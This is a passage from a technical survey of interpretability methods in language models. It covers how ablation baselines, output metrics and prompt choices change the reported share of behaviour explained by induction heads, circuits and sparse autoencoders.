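Removing the strongest induction heads lowered the scores of models with copying practice less than those of the natural-text models. Sabry and Belz think the practice spread induction over more heads, which can compensate for one another. If so, the smaller drop would mean that the remaining heads made up for the removed ones, not that the model relied less on induction overall. The natural-text models' drops of 15% to 23% may also partly reflect the loss of function vector heads, because Sabry and Belz did not exclude those from removal. Removing random heads improved the smallest model's score by 17%, so its figures deserve little weight.

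### What share of what

| Study | Quantity | Share the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Token-loss difference in small models without MLP blocks | Almost all, by ablation |
| Olsson and colleagues | Token-loss difference in models up to 13 billion parameters | At least 63% arose as induction heads formed, cause unproven |
| Crosbie and Shutova | Accuracy above guessing on alternating letters | 77% in Llama-3-8B and 39% in InternLM2-20B, including any work shared with function vector heads |
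| Sabry and Belz | Few-shot score in ordinary models up to 1 billion parameters | 15% to 23%, with the same overlap |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Few-shot accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters | No more than random heads, once function vector heads are safe |
| Kapl and colleagues | Loss late in a text, 3-billion-parameter models | Less than function vector heads in an ordinary model, more in grown and looped ones |
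| Şahin and colleagues | Average accuracy on abstractive tasks after training with little copying | A 1-billion-parameter model kept 95% of it |

None of these figures measures how much of in-context learning in general induction heads account for. The evidence suggests that induction heads supply most of the benefit small models get from a longer text, and much of larger models' ability to pick the right label from a prompt. Function vector heads matter more for producing answers that are not in the prompt.

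### An experiment on a large current model

The claim that remains open is the one Olsson and colleagues cared about most, that induction accounts for the majority of in-context learning in large models. A team with access to a large current model's weights could test it without training anything:

1. Score every head for induction on repeated random tokens, and for function vectors on a set of tasks reserved for this purpose.
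2. Run the model intact, with induction blocked, with function vector heads removed, and with both changes at once. Repeat with random heads from the same layers.
3. Record the loss at every position of long ordinary texts, separately for tokens that copying could predict and tokens that it could not.
4. Record few-shot accuracy separately for tasks with the answer in the prompt and tasks without it.
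5. Widen the group of heads until the effects stop growing, in case a large model spreads induction thinly.

To block induction without removing whole heads, the team could redirect only the attention that goes to tokens following an earlier match. Sending it to the first token would be sensible, because induction heads already attend there when they find no match. Heads that do other work besides induction would keep doing it, so the team would not have to decide in advance whether to class them as induction heads.

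If blocking induction removed more than half of the token-loss difference and barely changed the loss at position 50, the original claim would hold for the quantity that Olsson and colleagues defined. It would hold for few-shot learning only if blocking also removed more than half of the benefit from examples, including on tasks where the prompt does not contain the answer. The run with both changes would test whether the two groups of heads compensate for each other. If accuracy fell by 2 points with only induction blocked, by 20 with only function vector heads removed, and by 40 with both changes, then Yin and Steinhardt's method would have missed most of what induction can do.

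Experiments on a finished model can't show whether it needed induction heads to learn. Testing that would take another training run at scale, with a fairer rule than HAPAX's for which tokens to leave out of the loss. To neither reward nor punish copying, the rule would have to leave out the tokens where copying gives the wrong answer as well as those where it gives the right one. Most tokens in a long text have occurred before, so this rule would leave the model little to learn from.

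## What replaces the removed part and what counts as zero

An experimenter who blocks induction in a large model without removing whole heads has to redirect the blocked attention, and the result depends partly on where it goes. Every ablation involves a similar choice, because a transformer cannot run without some value in place of the removed part. Olsson and colleagues replaced the output of removed heads with zeros, while Crosbie and Shutova used averages, so the two teams could have reached different figures even on the same model.

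The replacement affects a recovered fraction in two ways. It stands in for everything the described mechanism leaves out, and it usually sets the loss that counts as 0%.

### Deleting information and adding false information

Suppose a head's output signals to later layers that the text is in English. Replacing that output with the head's output on a French text removes correct information and adds false information, which may do more harm than removal alone. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these effects deletion and spoofing. Only deletion reflects what the head contributed. Spoofing can make the model treat the text as a different text, or give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

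| Replacement | What it removes | Unnatural input it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Everything, including what the component outputs on every text | A value the component may never produce |
| Average output over a dataset | Whatever varies across the dataset | A blend that may resemble no real output |
| Output on a random other text | Whatever varies across the dataset | A normal output that contradicts the rest of the text |
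| Output on a matched prompt | Only the clue that differs between the two prompts | Few contradictions, though it may point to a wrong answer |
| Constant that does least harm | Whatever varies across the dataset | As little false information as a constant allows |

Some researchers add random noise to the representations of key tokens. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared this with swapping a key token for a similar one. They ran the model on the altered input, restored one component's original output, and measured how far the model recovered the right answer.

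In the name-completion task, name-mover heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise on the second "John", they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04) but less than half of it after noise (0.49), so the noise had evidently damaged more than the information it was meant to hide.

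The method also affects where a function appears to be. On factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", noise produced a clear peak in the early-to-middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, two to five times as high as the peak after a swap. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever a suitable token exists, though they do not call the noise results illusory. The choice of which token to swap matters too. Altering the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three main name movers with almost every technique, but altering the second "John" missed most of them.

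### The constant that does least harm

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed on a task without the component. The replacement must then carry no information about the current text, and the rest of the model must stay as it is. Zeros, averages and outputs from random texts all satisfy these conditions. If one of them harms the predictions more than another, the extra harm cannot come from losing the component, since both remove it completely. Li and Janson therefore choose the least harmful replacement, and call the method optimal ablation:

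best constant = the value a that minimises E[ D(full model, model with the component fixed at a) ]

Here E is the average over the task's texts, and D measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the full model's, for example by KL divergence.

A single constant is enough because no random replacement that ignores the current text can do less harm than the best constant. Suppose fixing a head's output at one value raises the loss by 0.2 nats on average, and fixing it at another raises it by 0.4. Choosing between them with equal probability for each text raises it by 0.3. The average increase from any random replacement is an average of the increases from its possible values, so it is never below the smallest of them. No formula gives the best constant directly, so Li and Janson start from the average output and improve it by gradient descent. If gradient descent doesn't reach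 the best value, the measured effect is slightly too large.

Researchers tested every attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 Small on the name task. Their reference was ablation with matched prompts, which share most of their tokens with the original prompts and so create few contradictions.

| Method | Effect under optimal ablation as a share of the effect under this method, median component | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
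|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Zero ablation made the median component look about nine times as important as optimal ablation did. It also ranked the components quite differently, so rescaling its scores would not correct them.

The differences remain large when researchers ablate everything outside a circuit. Among circuits with 1,000 connections, the lowest KL divergence from the full model was 62% lower under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling. Under optimal ablation, the name circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped by hand was also close to the best for its size. An automatic search improved on it by 29%, compared with 84% to 85% under the other methods, even with fewer connections. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the other methods penalise a good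 circuit for spoofing.

Another explanation is that a good score comes partly from fitting the constants. When most of the model is outside the circuit, the search can adjust many constants together. These constants cannot contain the answer to a particular prompt, but they could put the remaining heads in a state that compensates for the removed parts.

The claim that optimal ablation is the canonical method also depends on accepting the question it answers. If an engineer deletes a head's weights to save computation, the head's output becomes zero, so zero ablation correctly predicts the effect. A constant fitted to one task also keeps whatever information all the task's prompts share. In the name task every answer is a name, so the constants can still lead later layers to favour names.

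### What happens to the name circuit's 87%

Wang and colleagues' name circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference when they mean-ablated the heads outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, measured the same circuit in other reasonable ways:

- Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially.
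- Replacing outputs with those from a random three-name sentence, instead of the average over such sentences, lowered it.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of following the positions the circuit specifies, lowered it.
- Averaging over more three-name sentences raised it.

Some combinations scored above 100% and others scored below zero. The version that cuts connections at the specified positions most closely matches Wang and colleagues' claim about the circuit, and its median score was well above 100%. A researcher who had seen that score might have looked for different connections. Miller and colleagues also compared the methods of seven published circuit studies and found that no two were the same.

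The score also depends on whether the averaging or the division comes first. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit.

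The scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model gives the two names almost equal probability. An average of 87% can therefore include some prompts where the circuit scores far above 100% and others where it scores far below. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

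Miller and colleagues tested whether one ablation method is simply correct on tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from a known program. One of these models calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every text. This connection is essential under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but unnecessary under resampling, which substitutes the output from another text and so keeps the same positions. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on this model because earlier researchers judged circuits found by resampling against an answer based on zeros. When Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to work on connections and compared the results with the resampling answer, all three found the circuit perfectly.

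The correct circuit depends on the ablation as well as on the prompts. In the name task, under zero ablation, the circuit must include whatever makes the model expect a name. Mean ablation over sentences that all end in a name leaves that expectation in place. The 87% therefore measures how much of the model's choice of the right name the circuit explains, given that the model already expects a name.

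### 98.2% of the loss and a tenth of the compute

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of features. Researchers can study the choice of zero point separately in this case, because it changes the percentage explained but not the loss measured with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network. Replacing the stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the loss, on a scale where replacing it with zeros counts as 0%. But the resulting loss only matched that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

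Both figures describe the same rise in loss. Zeroing the whole stream at one layer deletes the token representation and the output of every earlier component, so the later layers receive no information about the input. This raises the loss so much that even a serious error is a small fraction of the increase. If zeroing raised GPT-4's loss by a hypothetical 10 nats, the missing 1.8% would be 0.18 nats. Loss falls slowly as developers add compute, so a rise of that size can cancel the benefit of most of a model's training.

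Google DeepMind's *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* reports losses for Gemma-7B. The full model's loss was 2.54 nats. Zeroing the residual stream raised it to 16.15 nats at layer 6 and to 30.36 at layer 13. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a loss of only 12.45 nats. The model does worse than uniform guessing when the stream is zeroed because it makes confident predictions that are wrong.

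*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* lists one autoencoder at each of these layers that produced almost exactly the same loss, 3.18 nats. The table shows their scores, along with what the same loss would score against two other baselines:

| What counts as 0% | Loss at 0% | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroed stream at layer 13 | 30.36 nats | 97.7% |
| Zeroed stream at layer 6 | 16.15 nats | 95.3% |
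| Uniform guessing | 12.45 nats | 93.5% |
| An invented small model | 3.50 nats | 33% |

The language model's loss rises by 0.64 nats with either the layer 6 or the layer 13 autoencoder, so the correct token typically gets about half the probability it had before. Yet the unrecovered share is half as large for the layer 13 autoencoder as for the layer 6 one.

Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with compute because even very poor reconstructions score highly against a zeroed stream. Their measure has a baseline that people can interpret, but GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted may match a weaker model's average loss and still make different mistakes. Neither figure measures how much of GPT-4 people understand, because the autoencoder replaces the stream at one layer while the rest of the model runs as usual, and it can reconstruct the stream well even if people can't interpret its features.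 They note that an infinitely large autoencoder could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time and reveal no structure.

### Evaluations since then

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, still uses the zero baseline despite this criticism. So do *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026). The zero baseline is easy to compute and to compare with older results.

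Karvonen and colleagues report the score alongside other tests, such as whether single features match known concepts, and consider good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient. Among the more than 200 autoencoders they trained, a design called Matryoshka recovered slightly less loss than the best of the other designs but did best on five of the eight measures.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a case in which loss recovered rose slightly while another score got worse. For one autoencoder design on the model Qwen3-8B, training on a hundred times as much data raised the loss recovered from 94.8% to 95.8%. An automatic interpretability score rose from 0.687 to 0.763. For this score, a language model describes each feature and then uses the description to predict which passages activate it. But a score for removing an unwanted association from a classifier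 fell from 0.120 to −0.154.

Google DeepMind released two large public collections of autoencoders, described in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Both papers instead use the plain rise in loss, in nats, as a main measure, which requires no zero point. They also report how much of the variation in the activity the autoencoder fails to reproduce, with the average activity as the baseline. This second measure does not show whether an error affects the model's predictions.

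The significance of a rise in nats also depends on which part of the model is replaced. Lieberum and colleagues point out that one attention or MLP layer usually contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so even a poor reconstruction of that layer may barely affect the loss. A rise of 0.05 nats would be excellent for an autoencoder that replaces the whole stream but terrible for one that replaces a layer whose complete removal raises the loss by only 0.06 nats. Publishing the losses from all three runs lets readers calculate both the rise and the percentage.

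### Five scores for one prediction

The output measure is a further choice. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and is completing "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". These invented probabilities describe three runs:

| Run | "Mary" | "John" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Mechanism kept | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
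| Ablated | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The share that the mechanism recovers depends on the measure:

| Measure | Full model | Mechanism kept | Ablated | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0 | 100% |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 63% |
| Loss | 0.36 | 0.87 | 1.61 | 59% |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 44% |
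| Accuracy, counting only the likeliest token | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

All five are correct. The mechanism favours "Mary" over "John" exactly as strongly as the full model does, but it does little to make a name more likely than "the". Accuracy reflects only that failure, which logit difference leaves out. Averaged over many prompts, accuracy changes more gradually, but it still doesn't reflect any change too small to alter the most likely token.

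Loss and KL divergence give similar results here but can differ when the mechanism predicts better than the full model. If keeping the mechanism gave "Mary" a probability of 0.90 and the other two tokens 0.05 each, the share recovered would be 120% by loss and 71% by KL divergence. Loss compares the predictions with the right answer, so the improvement raises the share, whereas KL divergence counts any difference from the full model's predictions as an error. KL divergence therefore suits a researcher who wants to reproduce the model, including its mistakes.

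Zhang and Nanda generally recommend logit difference for finding components. The subtraction cancels the effect of any head that raises the logits of all names equally, which is useful but does not help the model choose between them. They advise against probability because it can miss components that work against the right answer. After they swapped a name, the right answer's probability averaged only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Head 11.10, one of the two main heads that lower the right name's logit, scored −0.022, which fell short of their detection threshold of about −0.027, although logit difference detected the head easily. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and both harmful heads went undetected by that metric.

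The measure also influences where researchers think a model handles facts. Zhang and Nanda swapped the subjects in prompts to GPT-2 XL, then restored MLP outputs at different tokens. Restoring them at the subject's last token had 4.33 times the effect of restoring them at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times the effect when they measured logit difference.

### Scores above 100% and below zero

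A recovered fraction can exceed 100% because the mechanism leaves out something harmful, or because of the test data. "Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" reports scores above 100% for attention outputs at layer 27 of Gemma-7B. The test text differed from Gemma's training data, and replacing the layer's attention output with its average lowered the loss on that text. A less exact reconstruction could therefore give a lower loss than the original output.

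Miller and colleagues' version of the logit difference is zero when the circuit favours neither name and negative when it favours the wrong one.

A harmful mechanism can get a high score if ablation improves the model. Suppose the full model's loss is 3.00 nats, the ablated model's is 2.99, and the loss with only the mechanism kept is 3.02. The formula gives (2.99 − 3.02) / (2.99 − 3.00), or 300%, even though keeping only the mechanism produces the highest loss of the three. When the full and ablated losses are nearly equal, small measurement errors can also push the score to almost any value. Cutting scores off at 0% and 100% would hide these cases. It is better to report the losses without the percentage.

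### What to report with a percentage

For another team to reproduce a percentage, a report has to give:

- the model, and the exact components, connections or layer that the experimenters altered
- the text, including its source, the number and length of passages, and any tokens they left out
- the replacement, with the dataset behind any average or fitted constant
- the token positions at which they made the replacement
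- whether they altered the mechanism or everything outside it, and whether they damaged a normal run or repaired a corrupted one
- the output measure, and whether they averaged before or after dividing
- the unrounded results for the full model, the ablated model and the model with the mechanism kept
- the spread across prompts or passages, including the worst cases

For the Gemma-7B autoencoder at layer 13, a report could include the average losses on more than a million held-out tokens: 2.543 nats for the original model, 3.185 with the residual stream replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction, and 30.359 with it replaced by zeros. These losses put the share of loss recovered at 97.7%, and a reader who objects to zeros can recalculate it using the loss from another baseline.

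## Whether a measured share holds on other data and other tasks

Another team can reproduce a percentage reported in that much detail and still not know whether it describes the mechanism or the dataset. The name circuit's 87% comes from sentences built from 15 templates. If the circuit is how GPT-2 Small picks the right name, its score should stay about the same when the wording changes.

### The name circuit on changed sentences

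Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this with sentences that ought to defeat the circuit, which supposedly steers away from the repeated name. In one version, an added remark that Mary was happy comes before John gives away the drink, so both names occur twice. Another version mentions Mary a third time, so a procedure that avoids the most repeated name should answer "John". The team generated 200 prompts of each type and measured the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one:

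| Sentences | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type | 3.484 | 3.119 | 89.5% |
| Both names twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 128.5% |
| Right name three times, wrong name twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 258.6% |

The extra sentences make the task harder for the full model but not for the circuit, because of the ablation. In the circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive information only from the second "John", since other positions mattered little in the original sentences. Ablating everything else removes the information from the second "Mary". This in effect fixes "John" as the wrong name, so the circuit always avoids it, whereas in the full model head 8.6 divides its attention between the two repeated names.

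When the team searched for new circuits on the changed sentences, they found all the original heads. The new circuits' connections overlapped with the original circuit's by 92% for the first change and 85% for the second. The parts were therefore largely the same on new data, although the measured percentage did not hold.

### Circuits for different versions of a task

The same heads can also work together differently on different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every name-completion prompt that the model got right, and the circuits fell into groups that matched the format of the sentence.

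*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tests whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. It uses 32 versions of four tasks. Versions of the same task differ in syntax, complexity or subject matter, but not in what the model has to do. In the entity-binding task, for instance, a prompt puts a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to complete a sentence about what box D contains. Some versions differ only in which item of the list the sentence is about.

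The team used GPT-2 Small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each version they kept the 5% of connections that seemed most important, then ran the resulting circuit on other versions. They counted a transfer as failed if the borrowed circuit scored lower than the version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. The 136 pairs of versions gave these results:

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
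|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that task. Some of the failures on that task were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence, which is what induction heads do, transferred in every case, as a general mechanism should.

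The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are the best evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for what people call one task. A one-way transfer is harder to interpret because, as Rai and colleagues point out, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap.

They also showed that researchers cannot detect such a mixture from high faithfulness. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and a circuit found on entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mix of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for the entity-binding circuit. The mixed circuit shared 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both. A researcher who thought the mix was one task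 would have reported one mechanism with high scores.

Their remedy is to estimate which connections matter for each prompt, group prompts with similar patterns, and find a circuit for each group. The grouping separated the two versions in all seven pairs that showed no transfer, but the groups' circuits worked on clearly different prompts in only four of them. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random.

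### Different circuits for the same computation

Circuits can also differ when the mechanism is the same. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a copying task in which a model reads five tokens followed by a target and ten distractors, then sees the five tokens again and has to produce the target. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition. They ran three searches for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

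The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different bands overlapped by 0.366, only slightly less than the 0.385 overlap between circuits from two searches on separate samples of the same band. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence of specialisation.

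To test whether the differences mattered, the team started with the shared core, meaning the connections found in the circuits for all five conditions, and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, or 97% as much. In the smallest model, the gain on the other bands was 81% as large. Connections that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the four larger models, adding every connection shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the shared core and the full circuits.

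To test whether the method can detect separate mechanisms, the team trained small transformers on a task where one cue means "copy from the prompt" and another means "answer from a memorised table". In six of them, separate ablations confirmed that the attention heads did the copying and the MLP blocks held the table. In these models, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer of −6% on the same scale.

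Another of their tests is weaker than it looks. They replaced the residual stream at the last position with the stream from a prompt in another band, and in the four larger models the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time. But this worked best in the later layers, often close to the output, where the stream may already contain the answer, and swapping in an answer would work however the model had computed it.

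The results of Makou and colleagues and of Rai and colleagues are compatible. Both teams study connections between heads and MLP blocks, at much the same level of detail, but they change the inputs in different ways. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the required steps unchanged, while asking about the eighth item instead of the first, or adding a third person to a sentence, may change them. Their results differ more on how overlap relates to transfer. Makou and colleagues found almost no relation between the two within a model. In Rai and colleagues' data, median overlap was lower for pairs that transferred neither way (0.45) than for pairs that transferred one way (0.55) or both ways (0.54).

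The copying results weaken the case for reading one-way transfers as different mechanisms. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Under Rai and colleagues' rule, this would probably count as a one-way transfer, yet the other tests suggest a single mechanism. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words kept more connections. That explanation does not directly apply to Rai and colleagues' circuits, which were all the same relative size, but a harder version of a task may need more connections than a fixed 5% allows.

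Makou and colleagues also compared two ways of running a circuit. One keeps only the connections that the search selected, while the other keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. The second way raised the shared core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. The same circuit can therefore look far more complete when described as a list of components than as a list of connections.

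### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani studied the effect of using coarser or finer units. They looked for circuits in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, first among attention heads and MLP blocks, then among MLP neurons. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, name completion, questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of school science questions.

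For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much every unit mattered and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit was the set of units kept for at least half of its prompts. They then measured two properties. Consistency is how far the prompts of one task use the same units:

reuse = average share of a prompt's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

Specificity is whether the circuit matters more to its own task than other circuits do:

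specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating another task's circuit

They repeated the work with two methods of estimating importance, called EAP-IG and RelP:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
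| Mean specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Coarse circuits were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, ablating an unrelated task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost exactly as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were specific, but very few of their neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. These results come from zero ablation, and mean ablation gave the same pattern.

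The lack of specificity is partly a result of the coarse test. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is 24 components. With EAP-IG, an average of 20 to 24 of these were MLP blocks, depending on the task, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain most of them must overlap, and removing most of a model's MLP blocks would probably damage any task. RelP selected fewer MLP blocks in the two Gemma models, and the gaps there were about 13 points, but its gaps in the other three models were close to zero.

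The circuits differed more between methods than between tasks. The two methods' coarse circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

Some coarse components did look specific to one task. Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts, using only components that appeared for every prompt. Removing the shared part usually did the most harm, but addition was an exception. Removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

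A set of fine units can be consistent across prompts and still miss the mechanism, as happened with name completion. The researchers repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across name prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Averaging over prompts would therefore discard the features that select the name.

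The percentage measured for a coarse circuit may include the contribution of components that every task needs. A neuron circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour on one prompt may explain little about its behaviour on another. None of the tasks required long answers, and larger models may behave differently.

### Shifting the mix of data

These experiments compare a few tasks that researchers chose. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead measure how a component responds to a small shift in the whole mix of text. They call this response a susceptibility.

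Replacing a small fraction of a model's general training text with program code would slightly change the best weights, and some heads would be more affected than others. A head's susceptibility measures this effect using the head's excess loss, which is the amount by which small changes to its weights raise the average loss on general text. Up to a constant, the susceptibility is the rate at which the expected excess loss changes as the fraction of code rises from zero.

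Nobody has to retrain the model, because the same quantity follows from how two losses vary together:

susceptibility = −covariance(excess loss on general text, loss on code − loss on general text)

The estimate takes three steps:

1. Make many copies of the model that differ only by small random changes to one head's weights, favouring copies whose loss stays low.
2. For each copy, record two numbers: the excess loss on general text, and the loss on code minus the loss on general text.
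3. Calculate how the two vary together across the copies, and reverse the sign.

Replacing the code with a single token in its context gives a per-token susceptibility. For example, suppose three copies raise the average loss by 0, 0.01 and 0.02 nats, and the loss on one token by 0, 0.3 and 0.6 nats. The changes to the head that raise the average loss more also raise this token's loss more, so the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average susceptibility over all tokens, then interpret a negative value as a sign that the head promotes the token and a positive value as a sign that it opposes the token.

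They tried this on a model with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads and no MLP blocks. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text and looked for the main patterns in how the heads responded. In the strongest pattern, all the heads responded alike, mainly according to whether a token began or ended a word. This pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern, which separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest, accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. The same separation appeared in all four training runs they examined.

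So the method found a known general mechanism without anyone choosing a task, though in a very small part of the signal. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the approach to a model with 14 million parameters, where 780,000 per-token susceptibilities form clusters that correspond to patterns in ordinary language, mathematics and code.

Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between susceptibilities and the effects of ablation, so susceptibilities cannot substitute for loss saved. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities add new information, but it also means that a large susceptibility for a head does not imply that the model relies on that head. They add that the effect of the sampling settings on the estimates is poorly understood.

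### A component that matters everywhere

If ablating a component raises the loss on program code, contracts and novels, the component may carry out one computation that is useful in all three, three unrelated computations, or something that any computation needs. The second explanation is especially plausible for an MLP block, which has thousands of neurons. Li and Subramani found that all six task circuits in Llama-3.2-3B shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the start of the text, which suggests a supporting role.

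Ablating the whole component cannot distinguish these cases, and neither can counting shared units. The neuron circuits of different tasks barely overlapped, but so did the neurons that mattered for different prompts within one task. A better test starts by finding the part of the component that matters on one kind of text, such as a set of neurons, and then removes only that part on another kind. These invented results show what to look for:

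| What the researcher removes | Rise in loss on code | Rise in loss on contracts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block | 0.50 nats | 0.50 nats |
| The part found on code, if both use the same part | 0.45 nats | 0.42 nats |
| The part found on code, if the jobs are separate | 0.45 nats | 0.03 nats |

Removing a random part of the same size provides a control. A large rise in loss on both kinds of text would rule out the possibility that separate parts of the block do separate jobs, but the shared part might still only support other computations or handle only the last step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) gives the example of two tasks that both end in "yes" or "no", where shared heads could be weighing the evidence or only producing the answer.

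To separate a shared computation from shared support, a researcher has to use what the component does in one task to predict what happens when it is changed in another. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did this with GPT-2 Medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They compared name completion with a task in which the prompt lists three objects of different colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 most important heads for each task, 25 (78%) were the same.

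Li and Subramani object that such an overlap may only show that every task needs these heads. But Merullo and colleagues had evidence beyond the overlap. In name completion, inhibition heads keep the heads that copy names from attending to the wrong name. On the colour questions, the same inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, and the model was right only 49.6% of the time. If these heads do the same job in both tasks, making them attend to the wrong colours should make the copying heads avoid those colours.

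The researchers forced three inhibition heads, and one head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, but this alone is weak evidence because the researchers had specified which colours were wrong. The copying heads, which the researchers did not alter directly, provide better evidence. On questions the model had already answered correctly, these heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points, and their average contribution to the answer roughly tripled. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, so the result did not depend on the head that lowers logits.

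This is evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism for choosing among alternatives in a prompt. To make the same case for a component that matters on code, contracts and novels, a researcher would have to describe what it does on code, predict how a specific change to it would alter later components on contracts and novels, and then make the change.

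## Putting general mechanisms and task circuits on one scale

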